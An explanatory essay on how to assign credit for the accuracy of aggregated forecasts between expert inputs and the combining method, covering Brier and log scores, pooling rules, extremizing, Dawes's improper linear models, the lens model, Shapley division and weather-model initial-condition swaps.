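# Crediting forecasts built on expert judgement: how to tell good inputs from a good method

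## What an aggregated forecast is made of and what credit means

An aggregated forecast is a single prediction that combines the judgements of several people. Analysts use such forecasts in politics, finance, public health and other fields where data are too sparse, or change too fast, for a purely statistical model. The *inputs* may be probabilities from a panel of experts, answers to a survey, or prices from a market where people bet on events. The *method* is the rule or model that turns the inputs into the published number. It can be as simple as an average or as elaborate as the game-theoretic model behind Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's political forecasts. When an aggregated forecast does well, the credit may belong to the inputs, the method, or the combination of the two.

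Suppose an analyst has published very accurate probabilities for 100 political events, each calculated by putting estimates from the same ten specialists through a formula. The specialists may be excellent and the formula little more than an average, or the specialists may be mediocre and a clever formula may have corrected habitual errors that would have made their plain average poor. The published probabilities could be identical in both cases, so we can't tell from the record alone whether the specialists or the formula made them accurate.

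Whether a good record came from the specialists or the formula matters when one of them changes. If it came from the specialists and half of them retire, the forecasts will probably lose their accuracy, and a client would have done better to hire the specialists and skip the formula. If the formula was responsible, a new panel of similar people should do about as well, but a successor who goes back to plain averaging will lose most of the accuracy. A good record is a reason to trust future forecasts only so far as they keep what made the earlier ones accurate.

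### The parts of a forecast

*Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on combining expert judgement, describes a combined forecast as a function that takes in a set of individual forecasts and returns one. The two ways to improve the result are therefore to use better individual forecasts or a better function, though the review found no consensus on which function is best. Assigning credit requires a more detailed list than this. Most of the examples below come from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of people to forecast world events in tournaments sponsored by IARPA, the research branch of the US intelligence community.

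1. The choice of questions. Somebody decides what to forecast, and later which questions count. When Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, analysed the project's first year, they left out one question as a near miss and another that they thought misleading, on which the crowd's average had landed on the wrong side of 50%. They disclosed both omissions, and they only wanted to illustrate a technique. Still, dropping a question that the crowd got wrong flatters any rule that starts from the crowd.
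2. The choice of experts. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, describe how the project tracked everyone's accuracy, named the top 2% each year "superforecasters", and let them work together the year after.
3. The choice of variables. Some panels state the probability of the event outright. Others supply ingredients, such as how much influence each party to a negotiation has, and a model does the rest. Whoever drew up the list of parties has then already done part of the forecasting.
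4. The elicited numbers. The same people give better or worse answers depending on how one prepares them. Mellers, Stone and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, report that training in probabilistic reasoning and work in teams both made forecasters more accurate.
5. The combining rule: an average, a median, a regression, a simulation.
6. The modeller's own adjustments and settings. Baron and colleagues multiplied a forecast's weight by 0.6 for every day that it aged. Satopää and colleagues changed every forecast of exactly 0 or 1 to 0.01 or 0.99.

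Modellers usually present their settings as part of the method. They are inputs. Take extremizing, which means moving a pooled probability away from 50% to allow for evidence that the forecasters do not share. The usual formula works on the odds of an event, that is, its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. It raises the odds to a power *a*, which turns a probability *p* into

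pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

When *a* = 1, the forecast doesn't change. Baron and colleagues found that the best value of *a* ranged from 1.78 to 3.08 across four sets of pooled forecasts, all from one year of one tournament. A pooled probability of 60% (odds of 1.5) becomes 67% with *a* = 1.78 and 78% with *a* = 3.08. In later work they found cases where the best value was below 1, which pulls the forecast toward 50%.

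So the formula alone does not determine the forecast. Somebody has to choose *a*, either from past outcomes or from a feel for the panel, and both bring in outside information. The essay *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* lists the freedom to choose *a* among the reasons to be sceptical of extremizing. A modeller who picks a new value for each question in effect joins the panel and has the final say. A second analyst can check for this by applying the published rule to the experts' answers. If the resulting forecast is different, the first analyst used an undeclared input.

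### Scores and calibration

Credit is a difference between two scores, so the first step is to choose a score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A 75% forecast scores (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625 if the event happens and 0.5625 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline. Mellers and colleagues add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so their scores run from 0 to 2, and a 75% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.125. Halving their scores makes them comparable with scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

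The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. A 75% forecast of an event that happens scores ln 0.75 = −0.288. A 50% forecast scores −0.693 whether or not the event happens. Conventions differ here too. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) puts a minus sign in front, so that lower is better.

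Both scores are *proper*, meaning that forecasters can expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 75% expects a Brier score of 0.1875 for reporting 75%, 0.21 for reporting 90%, and 0.25 for claiming certainty. A plain count of correct calls does not penalise this exaggeration, because all three reports count as "yes". It also misses much of what a combining rule does. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) combines reports of 30% and 80% into 55% by averaging them, 57% by averaging their log odds, and 63% by multiplying their odds, and a count would treat all three results as the same "yes".

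Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores may rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. If 95 out of 100 events happen, a forecaster who says 99.9% every time beats one who says 80% every time on the Brier score (0.050 against 0.070) but loses on the log score (−0.346 against −0.292), because the log score heavily penalises near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. Anyone assigning credit should specify the score before looking at the results.

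Calibration is a narrower idea than accuracy. Forecasters are calibrated if events happen as often as their forecasts imply, so that those given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time. Baron and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that this has little to do with telling events apart. Someone who forecasts a 25% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on a quarter of days, is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which days will be wet. Someone who gives 2% to every true statement and 1% to every false one is terribly calibrated but separates true from false perfectly. The difference matters for credit because a method can fix bad calibration by relabelling the numbers, but relabelling a constant 25% can't show which days will be wet.

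### One panel, three pooled answers

Pooling means combining several forecasts into one. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance that polio will be eradicated by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. The mean is 50%, and the median, the middle value, is 60%. Another method is to average the log odds. Each probability is converted to odds (0.25, 1.5 and 2.33), and the natural logarithms of those odds (−1.386, 0.405 and 0.847) are averaged. Converting the average (−0.045) back to a probability gives 48.9%.

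The mean and the average log odds are close together here, but they diverge when one expert gives an extreme answer. If the most pessimistic epidemiologist said 1% instead of 20%, the median would stay at 60%, the mean would fall to 44%, and the average log odds would fall to 25%. The settings also affect the result. Extremizing the three original aggregates with *a* = 2.5 leaves the mean at 50%, raises the median to 73%, and lowers the log-odds result to 47%. The same expert judgements can therefore produce a published forecast between 47% and 73%, depending on the method and its settings.

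The right pooling rule depends on why the experts disagree. Tammet and his co-authors show this for pairs of reports. Averaging the probabilities is correct when each report describes a different possible case and only one of the cases applies. If both people started from the same prior probability and then saw independent evidence, multiplying their odds is correct, with an adjustment for the prior if it was not 50%. If they are repeating the same evidence to each other, averaging the log odds is correct, since hearing it twice adds nothing. Elkin and Pettigrew likewise hold that no single pooling strategy suits every occasion. A rule that works well for one panel may therefore be wrong for another, which makes it harder to assign credit to the rule.

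### Credit needs a named alternative

To credit part of a forecast is to claim something about how the forecast would have gone otherwise. The credit due to a component is how much worse the score would have been with a stated alternative in its place and everything else unchanged. For the Brier score, where lower is better:

credit = score with the alternative − actual score.

A negative result means that the component did harm. The idea is related to a standard philosophical account of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes that account as holding that one event causally depends on another if and only if the first would not have occurred without the second. Nobody can remove the panel from a panel forecast and score what is left, so the comparison needs a substitute for the panel. The philosopher Robert Northcott (2008) argues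 that causation always involves a contrast, in which one thing *rather than another* brings about one result rather than another.

How much credit a method or panel gets depends on what it is compared with. Satopää and colleagues found that, 30 days before a question resolved, plain averaging improved on the expected Brier score of a typical untrained forecaster by about 0.05. A proprietary formula that did exactly as well as the plain average on the same crowd would get a credit of 0.05 compared with asking one person, but zero compared with averaging. A vendor could correctly advertise the first figure, and a critic could correctly cite the second. Similarly, a panel of experts whose forecasts score 0.15 gets a credit of 0.10 against somebody who always says 50%, but only 0.01 against a panel of graduate students who would have scored 0.16.

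Saying that the experts deserve the credit is therefore incomplete without a comparison, and the sensible comparison is with whatever one would actually use instead. A client deciding whether to stop paying for the formula should compare it with the plain average, and one deciding whether to replace the panel should compare it with the panel they could actually recruit.

### When the parts work only together

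Naming the alternative is still not quite enough, because the answer may depend on what else the definition holds unchanged. Baron and colleagues' data show this. For each of 80 questions with two possible outcomes, they split the forecasters into a more expert half and a less expert half, based on how the forecasters rated their own expertise on that question. They then scored each half's mean forecast before and after extremizing.

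| Brier score (lower is better) | Mean as it stands | Mean after extremizing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated nonexperts | 0.196 | 0.139 |

The credit for using experts rather than nonexperts is 0.009 with the plain mean and −0.009 with extremizing, which puts the nonexperts ahead. Extremizing is worth 0.039 with the experts and 0.057 with the nonexperts. Baron and colleagues suggest that people who know they are missing information hold their forecasts closer to 50%, and that nonexperts do this more, which would leave more for extremizing to recover. The researchers chose the best *a* for each group on the same questions that they then scored, which makes the right-hand column look better than it would on new questions. The figures illustrate the problem, but 0.009 is a small gap, and they don't establish that nonexperts are the better panel.

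Satopää and colleagues found a similar dependence using a different measure of skill. Among superforecasters, the differences between the simple rules and a more elaborate Bayesian one were small and not statistically significant. Untrained people working alone gained more from the Bayesian rule than from any average. Whether the choice of rule matters therefore depends on the panel.

*Interaction* is the part of the gain that appears only when certain inputs are combined with a certain method. A forecaster who says 2% for true statements and 1% for false ones is a pure example. If half the statements are true, those forecasts earn a Brier score of 0.48, far worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. A rule that changes every forecast above 1.5% to 100% and the rest to 0% improves the score to a perfect 0. But if a forecaster says there is a 25% chance of rain every day, and it rains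 on a quarter of days, the same rule changes every forecast to 100% and worsens the score from 0.1875 to 0.75.

The perfect score of zero can't be credited to the rule alone, because the rule ruins the weather forecast, or to the forecaster alone, whose numbers are worse than useless at face value. More data would not settle how to divide the credit, because the improvement of 0.48 exists only when the two are combined. An analyst can still swap the inputs and the method separately and then split the improvement by some convention, but the split depends on the convention, so whoever reports it should say which one they used.

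## Score the inputs and a simple average first

The easiest check on a forecasting method is to score the experts' own numbers, and the plain average of those numbers, on the same questions the method answered. This requires that somebody kept the experts' numbers.

### What to keep on file

An analyst needs three records, and somebody has to make all of them before the outcomes are in.

- Every forecast, with its date, the exact question and the rule for settling it. This includes forecasts that the analyst later revised and questions that the analyst later dropped.
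- The raw inputs as they stood when the method used them. Experts who see a model's output may move their estimates toward it, and an average of their new estimates then contains some of the model's work.
- The version of the method, with its settings. Otherwise nobody can rerun it, or tell whether the forecasts improved because the experts got better or because the modeller changed a parameter.

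When experts supply only the inputs to a model, averaging those inputs doesn't produce a forecast, so before running the model the analyst should also ask each expert to estimate the probability of the event directly.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes recommended record keeping to clinicians who trusted their intuition over formulas. People remember the striking successes, but a list of predictions written in advance makes the failures just as easy to find. The list can't, however, correct for forecasts that bring about their own success. Dawes describes a waiter who expects a poor tip, neglects the table and gets a poor tip as a result.

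A hit rate without the list of questions shows very little. An analyst who got 70 out of 100 forecasts right can report 88% by leaving out 20 of the misses. Even a hit rate that covers every question should be compared with the base rate, which is how often such events happen. If 92% of national leaders survive a typical year in office, an analyst who was right about 90% of them did worse than someone who always predicted survival.

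Dawes describes a 1976 study by Libby, who asked 43 loan officers to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios the officers had requested. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly, well above the 50% expected from guessing. But the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, and only 9 of the 43 officers did better.

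### Why a mean beats its average member

Suppose that several people forecast the same event. Call their forecasts p₁, p₂ and so on, their mean *m*, and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Each person's error splits into a distance from the mean and the error of the mean:

pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − m) + (m − y).

Squaring both sides gives

(pᵢ − y)² = (pᵢ − m)² + (m − y)² + 2(pᵢ − m)(m − y).

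Now average this over the forecasters. The last term disappears, because distances above and below a mean cancel out. Rearranging what remains gives the averaging identity:

(m − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − m)².

The squared error of the mean forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of those forecasts. For example, three forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for an event that happens have squared errors of 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. The mean forecast is 0.6 and the variance is 0.06, so the squared error of the mean is 0.22 − 0.06 = 0.16. If the event doesn't happen, the individual squared errors average 0.42 and the squared error of the mean is 0.36. Averaging reduces the squared error by 0.06 either way, so an analyst can calculate the gain before knowing the outcome.

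On the Brier score, the mean of several experts' forecasts always does at least as well as the experts do on average, and strictly better whenever they disagree. The gap between the two scores is the variance of the forecasts, which can't be negative. This is true on every question, and therefore over any set of questions, however good or bad the experts are, as long as both scores cover the same people. So if a company reports that its model beat the average score of the experts who supplied its inputs, a simple average of their forecasts would also have beaten it if they disagreed at all.

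In the experiments reported in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, participants often wrongly assumed that averaging two people's estimates would not reduce the typical error. The economist Charles Manski attributes the "wisdom of crowds" to algebra.

The guarantee applies to squared error and the arithmetic mean, not to every way of combining forecasts. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) attribute the identity behind it to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), and complain in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that people often cite it as the reason all combinations of forecasts work. A median can do worse than its average member: if two people say 10%, one says 100%, and the event happens, the median scores 0.81 while the members average 0.54. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) extends the proof to unequal weights, but a weighted mean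 is then guaranteed to do at least as well as the members' average only if that average uses the same weights. An analyst who put all the weight on the person who said 0.3 would score 0.49, worse than the members' unweighted average of 0.22.

Nor does the mean have to beat the best member. The person who said 0.9 scored 0.01.

### How much averaging gains

More disagreement is not always better. If the forecast of 0.3 is replaced with a forecast of 0, the variance rises from 0.06 to 0.14, but the members' average error rises more, from 0.22 to 0.39, so the mean's own error rises from 0.16 to 0.25. For this reason, Wood and colleagues argue that people who combine forecasts should manage a trade-off and stop trying to maximise diversity.

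When members disagree, a member's own score is a poor guide to how much the group's score would fall without that member. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five AI models, using 113 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. On their scale, always saying 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but the best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower than the best team with it. Dropping GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so alike that either could replace the other. The 1.7 is a rough figure, because the researchers chose the teams on the same questions they scored and calculated no confidence intervals.

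Shared errors also limit what a larger panel can do. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025), a study of professional forecasts of US growth and inflation, uses a simple model in which every pair of forecasters has equally correlated errors. If that correlation is *r*, and the forecasters are unbiased and equally accurate, the expected squared error of an average of *k* forecasts is

r + (1 − r)/k

times the error of one forecaster. With *r* = 0.6, two forecasters bring the error down to 80% of one person's and five bring it down to 68%, but no number of them can get it below 60%.

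Ashton and Ashton (1985), in *Aggregating Subjective Forecasts*, found the same flattening at the publisher Time, Inc. Thirteen executives, managers and sales staff estimated how many advertising pages *Time* magazine would sell in a year, given figures from part of that year. Each made 42 estimates, covering 14 past years in random order. Individual estimates were off by 10.5% on average, averages of two people by 8.9%, averages of five by 7.7%, and the average of all thirteen by 7.2%. A fair simple-average baseline therefore has to include every expert whose numbers went into the method, because an average of only two would be too easy to beat.

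### The counterpart for the log score

Averaging log odds has a matching property when the log score does the judging. To pool this way, take the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities that the event happens, *A*, and the geometric mean of their probabilities that it doesn't, *B*. (The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product.) The pooled probability of the event is A/(A + B), and its logarithm is

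ln A − ln(A + B).

The members' average log score is ln *A* if the event happens and ln *B* if it doesn't. The other part, −ln(*A* + *B*), is a bonus that is the same in both cases. It can't be negative, because a geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, and the two ordinary means add up to 1.

For forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, *A* is 0.545 and *B* is 0.304, so the pooled probability is 64%. The members' average score is −0.607 if the event happens and −1.192 if it doesn't. The pooled forecast scores −0.443 and −1.028 respectively, so the bonus is 0.164 either way.

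The plain mean also beats the average member on the log score, as *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)* proves, but the margin depends on the outcome. Here the mean of 60% gains 0.096 if the event happens and 0.276 if it doesn't. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) shows that each proper score has its own pooling rule, which gives the largest guaranteed improvement over picking an expert at random. That rule is the mean for the Brier score and the average of the log odds for the log score. An analyst who scores a method with the log score should therefore compare it with average log odds as well as with the mean. Otherwise, the method may get credit for a gain that comes from matching the pooling rule to the score.

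### Models of the judge

A formula that imitates how a judge usually weighs the evidence can be more accurate than the judge, even when there is only one judge. A tired or distracted judge may rate the same case differently on Monday and on Friday, and those random differences reduce accuracy. The formula rates the same case the same way every time.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether this is enough to beat the judge. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had examined 861 psychiatric patients' results on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, which gave 11 scores per patient. They rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic on an 11-step scale. For each psychologist, Goldberg ran a regression that predicted the psychologist's *ratings* from the 11 scores, without using the patients' true diagnoses. Goldberg then compared both the ratings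 and the regression's predictions with the diagnoses.

The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model of a psychologist had 0.31. The model was more accurate than the psychologist it was based on in 25 of 29 cases. Even when Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models did better in 72% of the comparisons. The gain is small but remarkable, since the models' only information about the diagnoses came from the psychologists' ratings.

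Averaging the psychologists' ratings helped more than modelling them. The mean rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35, higher than the typical model's, and a model of that mean rating had a lower correlation of 0.33.

Later research mostly supports Goldberg. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), a meta-analysis of studies that replaced judges with models of themselves ("bootstrapping"), found that the models were more accurate than the judges, especially where the outcome was objective. In Libby's study, loan officers did slightly better than their models, at 74% against 72%, but when Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, many of which had very lopsided distributions, 72% of the models beat their loan officers. The result therefore depended on the modeller's choice of scale.

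### The lens model equation

The lens model is a way to work out why a judge's accuracy differs from that of the judge's model. It treats the judge as someone who sees the outcome only through a set of cues, such as the 11 questionnaire scores. Goldberg used this version of its equation:

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²).

All the terms are correlations:

- *Rₑ* is the correlation between the outcome and the best linear formula for predicting it from the cues. It measures how predictable the task is, and the judge has no control over it.
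- *G* is the correlation between that formula's predictions and those of the judge's model. It measures knowledge, in the sense of giving the cues the right relative weights.
- *Rₛ* is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the judge's model. It measures consistency.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained in the outcome and in the ratings. It measures knowledge of a different kind, about patterns that no weighted sum of the cues can capture.

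Replacing the judge with the model raises consistency to 1 and removes the term containing *C*, so the model's accuracy is G × Rₑ. The model is more accurate than the judge if the judge loses more accuracy through inconsistency than they gain by recognising complicated patterns.

For Goldberg's typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *Rₑ* was 0.46, *Rₛ* was about 0.77 and *C* was only 0.08. The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The psychologist's accuracy is 0.24 from the first part of the equation plus 0.05 from the second, or 0.29, which differs from the reported 0.28 because the terms are rounded averages over 29 people. The psychologists' skill at reading complicated patterns in the scores, which they had believed diagnosis depended on, added 0.05 to their accuracy, less than the 0.07 they lost through inconsistency.

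The equation also explains why a model of the *mean* rating was no improvement. Averaging 29 people had already cancelled most of their random variation and raised *Rₛ* from 0.77 to 0.89. Averaging and modelling partly fix the same fault, so an analyst can't add their separate gains together.

A judge who followed a complicated rule with perfect consistency would still have a low *Rₛ*, because the model contains only a weighted sum. Correlations also ignore calibration. If a judge's probabilities were all 20 points too high, the correlation would be unchanged, but the Brier score would be considerably worse.

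### Random and equal weights

In 1972, Dawes withdrew his claim from a year earlier that the judge deserves the credit for knowing how to weigh the evidence, and that the model only applies the judge's weights more reliably. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), he describes asking a research assistant to try weights chosen at random. The assistant fixed only the direction of each variable, so that higher test scores, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. The random formulas did about as well as the models of the experts.

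Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the comparison in 1974, using 10,000 random formulas for each data set, and Dawes's 1979 article gives the results. Three of the five tasks were about graduate students. In two of these, separate groups of students predicted the first-year grades of psychology students at Illinois. In the third, an admissions committee at Oregon rated applicants whom the faculty later assessed. In the fourth task, people learned to estimate values that the experimenters had assigned to ellipses. The fifth was Goldberg's. The figures are correlations with the true outcome, and the regression column uses weights the researchers estimated from actual outcomes and tested on other cases.

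| Task | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

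Dawes calls a formula *improper* if its weights come from anything other than a fit to the outcomes, such as intuition, chance or a decision to weight all variables equally. Equal weights beat both the judges and the models of the judges in all five tasks. They also beat the regression in three of the four tasks where Dawes gives a figure for it, because small samples make estimated weights unreliable. The regression did better only in the psychiatric task, which had 861 patients.

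The judges' weights therefore added nothing beyond what equal weights would have. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". The table supports only the part about adding. It shows that the weights hardly matter, but every column in a row uses the same variables, so the researchers never tested a worse choice of variables.

A 1972 study by Einhorn, which Dawes also describes, gives better evidence that experts know what to look at. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded several features of each, and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival once Einhorn combined them in a regression. A hospital that kept only the overall ratings would have concluded that the doctors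 knew nothing useful.

If a model combines variables that experts have judged, beating the experts' overall opinions is weak evidence that the model has the right structure, because nearly any formula that gets the direction of each variable's effect right may also beat them. The analyst should put the variables on a common scale, add them up with equal weights, and check whether the model predicts better than that sum.

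### A ladder of baselines

The comparisons fit together as a ladder, from the forecast that needs the least knowledge up to the one that the analyst published. Here is an invented example, for a panel whose questions resolve "yes" 30% of the time:

| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Base rate: 30% on every question | 0.210 |
| Average member | 0.190 |
| Best member, chosen in advance | 0.175 |
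| Simple average | 0.160 |
| Published output | 0.155 |

The published output beats the average member by 0.035. Simple averaging accounts for 0.030 of that, and the method for the other 0.005.

*From the base rate to the average member.* Any gain at this step is credited to the experts' knowledge of individual questions. For quantities such as sales or prices, a forecast of no change serves as the base rate. The base rate should come from earlier events, because nobody knew the true frequency among the panel's own questions beforehand. If the average member does worse than the base rate, the experts may still be worth consulting, because the mean of their forecasts can beat it when their individual errors cancel out.

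Credit for the gap between the average member and the best one belongs to whoever picked that member, and only if they picked before seeing the results. Suppose ten forecasters are equally skilled, and luck moves each one's score independently by a standard deviation of 0.02. On average, the luckiest of the ten will look about 0.03 better than the rest. In the Time, Inc. study, the best of the thirteen people was off by only 3.9%, against 7.2% for the simple average, but Ashton and Ashton identified that person from the results. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) suggests the winner of a forecasting contest as a natural standard of comparison, and cites a crowd that missed by 16.5% where the winner missed by 0.9%. This shows that crowds can be far off, but nobody could have followed the winner's advice without knowing who would win.

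If the simple average scores better than the best member, the credit belongs to the panel as a group, in particular to the differences between its members' mistakes, and none belongs to a proprietary formula. The average can also score worse than the best member, if that member really is much better than the others and the analyst knows who it is.

The method can be credited only with the published output's improvement over the simple average. That improvement may still be luck if there are few questions, and it includes any adjustments the modeller made by hand. If one of the inputs is a market price, the output should also score better than that price submitted unchanged.

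The Time, Inc. study shows how easily an extra input can be mistaken for a better method at this last step. Ashton and Ashton asked an executive who had worked with the thirteen forecasters to rank them by likely accuracy, then gave more weight to those near the top. The error fell from 7.2% to below 6%. But when they ranked the same people by seniority and weighted them in the same way, the result was worse than with equal weights. The improvement came from the executive's knowledge of the forecasters, without which the weighting formula did not help.

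## Swap the inputs and the method separately

The top step of the ladder, from the simple average to the published output, shows how much the method adds with the panel the analyst had. It can't show how much the method would add with a different panel, or how well a better panel would do with simple averaging. To find out, an analyst has to change the inputs and the method one at a time and score the forecasts again.

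### The two-by-two test

The test needs the inputs and method being evaluated, plus the inputs and method the client would use instead. The analyst runs both methods on both sets of inputs and scores all four sets of forecasts on the same questions, because a better score on different questions might only mean that those questions were easier.

Here is an invented example:

| Brier score (lower is better) | Simple mean | Tuned rule |
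|---|---|---|
| Weak inputs | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Strong inputs | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Changing both the inputs and the method improves the score by 0.10, from 0.20 to 0.10. If the analyst changes the inputs first, the new inputs improve the score by 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05 and the new method then improves it by 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. If the analyst changes the method first, the new method improves the score by only 0.20 − 0.18 = 0.02 and the new inputs then improve it by 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08. The forecasts are the same in both calculations, but the method's credit is more than twice as large in the first.

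The interaction is the difference between the method's two credits:

(0.15 − 0.10) − (0.20 − 0.18) = 0.03.

The difference between the inputs' two credits, 0.08 − 0.05, gives the same answer. If there were no interaction, the order of the swaps wouldn't matter.

As a shortcut, many studies remove one component at a time from the finished system. This is simple when the component is a single item, such as a market price shown to an AI forecaster. In the example, going back to the weak inputs loses 0.08 and going back to the simple mean loses 0.05. These losses add up to 0.13, more than the whole improvement, because each removal also eliminates the interaction, so the sum counts it twice. Adding one component at a time to the old system misses the interaction, so the gains of 0.05 and 0.02 leave 0.03 of the improvement unexplained. Removing components one at a time can also make useful ones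 look worthless if they duplicate each other, as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did in the team of AI models, even though dropping both at once might make the forecasts much worse.

All four scores are necessary. Without the 0.18, an analyst would see that the inputs improved the score by 0.05 and the method by another 0.05, and might report that they deserve equal credit. That would be right if the missing score were 0.15 instead of 0.18. The tests of Bueno de Mesquita's model on European Union decisions have a similar gap.

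An interaction can also depend on the units used to measure the gain. A rule that cuts every panel's Brier score by 20% takes a weak panel from 0.20 to 0.16 and a strong one from 0.15 to 0.12. The gains are 0.04 and 0.03, so there is an interaction in points but none in percentages. The tuned rule above cuts the weak panel's score by 10% and the strong panel's by a third, so its interaction exists on both scales.

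Most decisions don't require anyone to divide the credit. A client who already has the strong inputs should value the tuned rule at 0.05, and one who has only the weak inputs should value it at 0.02. A client who has neither the strong inputs nor the tuned rule, and can afford only one, should buy the inputs, because they would give a score of 0.15, which is better than the 0.18 the rule would give.

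### The Shapley division

Sometimes people do want a single division, for example to share a bonus between the experts and the modeller. A common choice is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a group of players wins together. It gives each component its average credit over all possible orders. With two components there are only two orders:

- inputs: (0.05 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.065
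- method: (0.05 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.035

The shares add up to the full 0.10. Each component gets what it earns alone, plus half of the interaction.

Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total. A component that never changes the score must get nothing, and two components that always have the same effect must get equal shares. If the score is an average over questions, the shares for a set of questions must be the average of the shares for the individual questions. These are reasonable conditions for a fair division, but they are not facts about forecasting.

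The division also depends on how many components the analyst counts. Suppose the strong inputs consist of better experts and better training, and the 0.03 interaction appears only when the experts, the training and the tuned rule are all in place. If the analyst counts these as three components, each gets a third of the interaction, and the method's share falls from 0.035 to 0.030 even though the forecasts are the same. An analyst who reports a Shapley division should therefore publish the four scores beside it, so that readers can divide the credit differently.

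### Exchanging starting conditions between weather models

Weather forecasters have run a nearly complete version of the test. Their inputs are the starting conditions, a forecasting centre's estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, based on satellite and other observations. Their method is a computer model that calculates how the atmosphere will develop. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and its US counterpart each have their own starting conditions and model, so you can't tell from the published forecasts alone whether a difference in accuracy comes from the starting conditions or the model.

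Magnusson, Chen and colleagues (2019) separated the effects of the initial conditions from those of the model in *Dependence on initial conditions versus model formulations for medium-range forecast error variations*. They used a third model, from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL), which could start from either centre's conditions.

| Model | European starting conditions | US starting conditions |
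|---|---|---|
| European model | run | not run |
| GFDL model | run | run |
| US operational model | not run | run |

The comparison used forecasts from every fifth day over a year, scored mainly on the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns. It took the UK Met Office's estimates as the true values, so that neither centre's own estimates would determine the result.

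At five to seven days ahead, the European and GFDL models had similar typical errors over each hemisphere when both started from European conditions. Both did significantly better than the two models that started from US conditions. Better inputs therefore improved the GFDL model's forecasts, but replacing it with the European model brought no clear gain beyond that. The starting conditions explained most of the differences in typical error up to at least eight days ahead, or five days for rain. Bias, meaning whether forecasts were too high or too low on average, depended mainly on the model, so which component mattered more depended on the score used.

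A single case could have led to the opposite conclusion about whose inputs were better. On 7 March 2016, the European centre issued an exceptionally poor six-day forecast for Europe. The GFDL model also did worse that day with European starting conditions than with US ones, which points to the European conditions as the cause, although they were better on average.

A model can be essential to a forecast even if swapping it for another good one changes little. Magnusson and his co-authors interpret the result as a sign that two very different models had reached similar quality. They also cite earlier work that found models and starting conditions had contributed about equally to the improvement in forecasts over several decades. The two findings are compatible because the first compares rival centres in the same year, while the second compares a centre with its own past.

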